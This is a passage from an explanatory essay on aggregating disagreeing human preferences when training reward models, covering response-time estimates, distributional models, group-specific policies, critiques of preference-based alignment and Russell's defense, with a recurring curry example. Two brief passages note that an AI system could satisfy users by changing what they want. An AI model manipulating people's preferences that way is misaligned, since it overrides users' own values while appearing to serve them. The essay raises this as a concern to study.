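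If we ignore how long people take to choose, this model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities, with c equal to 2b. The times add information about the strength of preferences that the choices lack. Suppose c is 24, just high enough for the chicken curry to win the vote. The model predicts that the meat-eaters would take about eight times as long on average as the vegetarians to choose, which shows that their preference is much weaker.

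The method converts each choice and its response time into an estimate of the difference in utility. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average converges to the true average difference, which is 0.395 in favor of the chickpea curry. The conversion requires b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest decisions. They prove that the method works even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. The distortion is then 1, which is what knowing everyone's utilities would achieve.

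They tested the new method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the new method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while a Bradley-Terry model leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small because ignoring people's differences did little damage in this case.

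Choosing between two sums of money is also much simpler than comparing two long chatbot answers. The common datasets for training language models don't include response times, so nobody has tried the method on them. The method assumes that everyone has the same b, meaning everyone is equally cautious. If that is wrong, hasty annotators appear to have strong preferences and careful ones appear indifferent.

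*ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, deals with this by comparing times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. It suggests that annotators who are always fast may do poor work, and the method would mistake their speed for strong preferences if it compared times across annotators. But without that comparison, the times don't show whether one person cares more than another.

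### Keeping the disagreement visible

A reward model can also represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional models give each response a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response or judge it by different standards.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A distributional model did so for only 13 percent when each response was scored by the low end of its range. It judged helpfulness with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreak prompts came from the cautious scoring, because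 the same distributional model preferred the harmful response for 32 percent of them when responses were scored by their average.

A cautious rule of this kind would choose the chickpea curry if the model had everyone's utilities, since nobody values it below 0.9. But the model still learns from comparisons, and a 55–45 split between two recipes is consistent with many sets of utilities. Distributional models are therefore better at detecting disagreement than at determining what would be best for people on average.

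If developers know who is asking, they don't need to give everyone the same answer. Giving the chicken curry to meat-eaters and the chickpea curry to vegetarians raises average utility to 1, which no single recipe can achieve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for this that also works when groups overlap, as when a user is both a vegetarian and a parent. It uses one comparison per person to learn a single policy that takes the user's groups into account.

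The method guarantees for every group at once the same distortion that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. If a group's members share a favorite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1 percent of users requires ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10 percent.

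Brodkey and colleagues tried the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and used other people's ratings to measure the result. For the worst-off of six groups, distortion (lower is better) averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random did better than Nash learning, at 1.12. Training a single policy for everyone had raised the average for the whole population but made several groups worse off.

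The results were similar when a language model rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of different people, with worst-group distortions of 1.07 and 1.36. A random answer did much worse, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were false. Both studies are small, and the researchers chose the groups after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, so the benefit could be smaller for groups chosen without seeing any ratings.

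Giving different people different answers works better for matters of taste than for matters of fact. Someone who believes that cooked rice keeps for ten days would prefer an answer that agrees, and a policy tailored to people with that belief would give them that answer. Tailoring answers also doesn't help when one answer has to serve everybody, as with a recipe for a shared dinner.

### Whether an agreed ranking would capture values

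Suppose all the annotators were vegetarians and agreed on every pair of recipes they compared. A model could learn their ranking perfectly without capturing their reasons for avoiding meat. Some may care about animals, while others follow a religion or worry about their health. All would choose a chickpea curry over a chicken curry, but they might disagree about fish sauce, eggs from caged hens or a leather sofa.

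One of the main objections in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is that preferences do not fully capture human values. The paper argues that "preference" is a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Values such as honesty, health and beauty are thick concepts, which describe something as well as judge it. People construct their preferences from such values and other reasons, so a model that has learned only the preferences may extend them to new situations in ways people would reject.

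Another objection is that some options can't be ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It may be that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in the second country would make moving the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. An annotator asked to compare the two must still give an answer, and a reward model that gives every option one number can't represent a pair in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal.

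Some evidence suggests that this is common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that about half of the participants in a study with two decision-making experiments made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. Incomparable options could explain this, but so could participants' uncertainty about what they wanted.

Preferences also change. When people change their minds because they learn something, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see aiming for what a person would prefer if they were better informed as a partial solution. It is less clear what to do when someone's values change, or when people lower their expectations to fit bad circumstances, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system can itself shape people's preferences. A system could therefore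 satisfy its users completely by changing what they want, and the paper argues that a test based only on expressed preferences can't distinguish this from respecting users.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through the choice between the two countries without pretending to know the right answer. They would still collect comparisons, but treat them as evidence about a standard rather than as the goal. Annotators already provide such evidence, because they are usually asked which response is more helpful or more harmless, not which one they would personally enjoy.

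This only shifts the disagreement, because people also disagree about what a good assistant should do. Negotiation may settle that more fairly than counting labels, but Li points out that it puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, which is easier for those that have institutions for doing so.

### The case for speaking of preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends preferences by defining them much more broadly. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, they are "all-encompassing" and include everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes them as preferences about complete futures, including uncertain ones. Someone who values honesty prefers futures with less lying. Someone who avoids meat for the sake of animals prefers futures in which fewer animals suffer, and this preference affects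 their choices about hens and sofas as well as curry.

Russell avoids the word "values" because it suggests that engineers will choose a moral system and build it into machines. In a passage reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes instead that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He says that when an action affects people who want different things, whoever decides, whether an AI system or the United Nations, has to make a trade-off.

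The broad definition largely answers the objection about thin concepts, because the reasons behind a choice of curry show up in a person's preferences about other things. It is less helpful with options that can't be ranked, because a person could know everything about both countries, think for years, and still find neither life better than the other. Russell's framework builds on a theory of rational choice that assumes people can compare any two options.

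Russell also accepts several difficulties his critics raise. He asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035, warns that it could mold people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and lists conflicts between people as an open problem. He distinguishes choices from preferences. A chess player who blunders didn't want to lose, so a machine has to allow for the limits of human thinking when it interprets what people do.

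The two sides are therefore closer on preference ranking than they seem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat an annotator's choice between two responses as evidence about a standard, and Russell would treat it as evidence about what someone wants from the whole future. On either view, a model that has learned the ranking perfectly has learned only evidence about that standard or those wants.

### What more candidates could change

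Sampling more candidates can resolve a disagreement if one of them suits everybody. Suppose one in 50 of the reference policy's responses is a curry recipe with both a chicken and a chickpea version, which everyone values at 1. Best-of-64 then has a 73 percent chance of drawing at least one. Such a recipe also has the highest Borda count, so the reward model would select it. Some real disagreements may be similar. For example, a short answer followed by optional details may satisfy both people who want brevity and people who want depth.

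But if everyone values the combined recipe at 0.98 because it is a little long, the majority still prefers the plain chicken curry. The reward model then scores the chicken curry higher, so a larger n makes the combined recipe less likely to be selected, even though annotators value it more on average than either of the others.

Longer rankings from each person may help more than a larger n. A person who ranks ten dishes and puts every meat dish at the bottom is probably a vegetarian, which a single comparison can't show. The proof that no method can beat the distortion limit applies only when each person provides one comparison. With several comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the limit only for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other one in head-to-head votes. These methods include RLHF and Nash learning, but a method that used patterns in each person's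 choices might do better.

This is an argument for longer rankings but not for PRO, which gives each response a single score for everyone and so discards the information about who ranked what.

More comparisons of the usual kind only bring the reward model closer to the Borda order. More annotators help if the original ones were unrepresentative. But in the Pell Grant example, the low-income students are outvoted even if the annotators represent the company's customers perfectly.

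Sampling more candidates mainly affects one of the objections about values, that rankings don't reveal people's reasons. Comparisons that include fish sauce and caged eggs would help a reward model distinguish people who care about animals from people who care about their health, but more curry recipes of the same kind wouldn't.

Sampling more responses doesn't make it easier to choose between options that can't be ranked. If the votes split evenly, the options might be equally good, people might disagree about them, or each person might find them impossible to compare. Timing the annotators or asking each of them repeatedly could help separate these cases. More candidates also don't show what the annotators will want in ten years, or whether the system has influenced what they want now.

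The choice of recipe also depends on how to weigh a mild preference held by many people against a strong one held by fewer. Developers can average utilities, use majority voting, or adopt a rule that protects the worst-off. They choose among these when they design the training method, often without noticing, and sampling more candidate responses doesn't help determine which is right.
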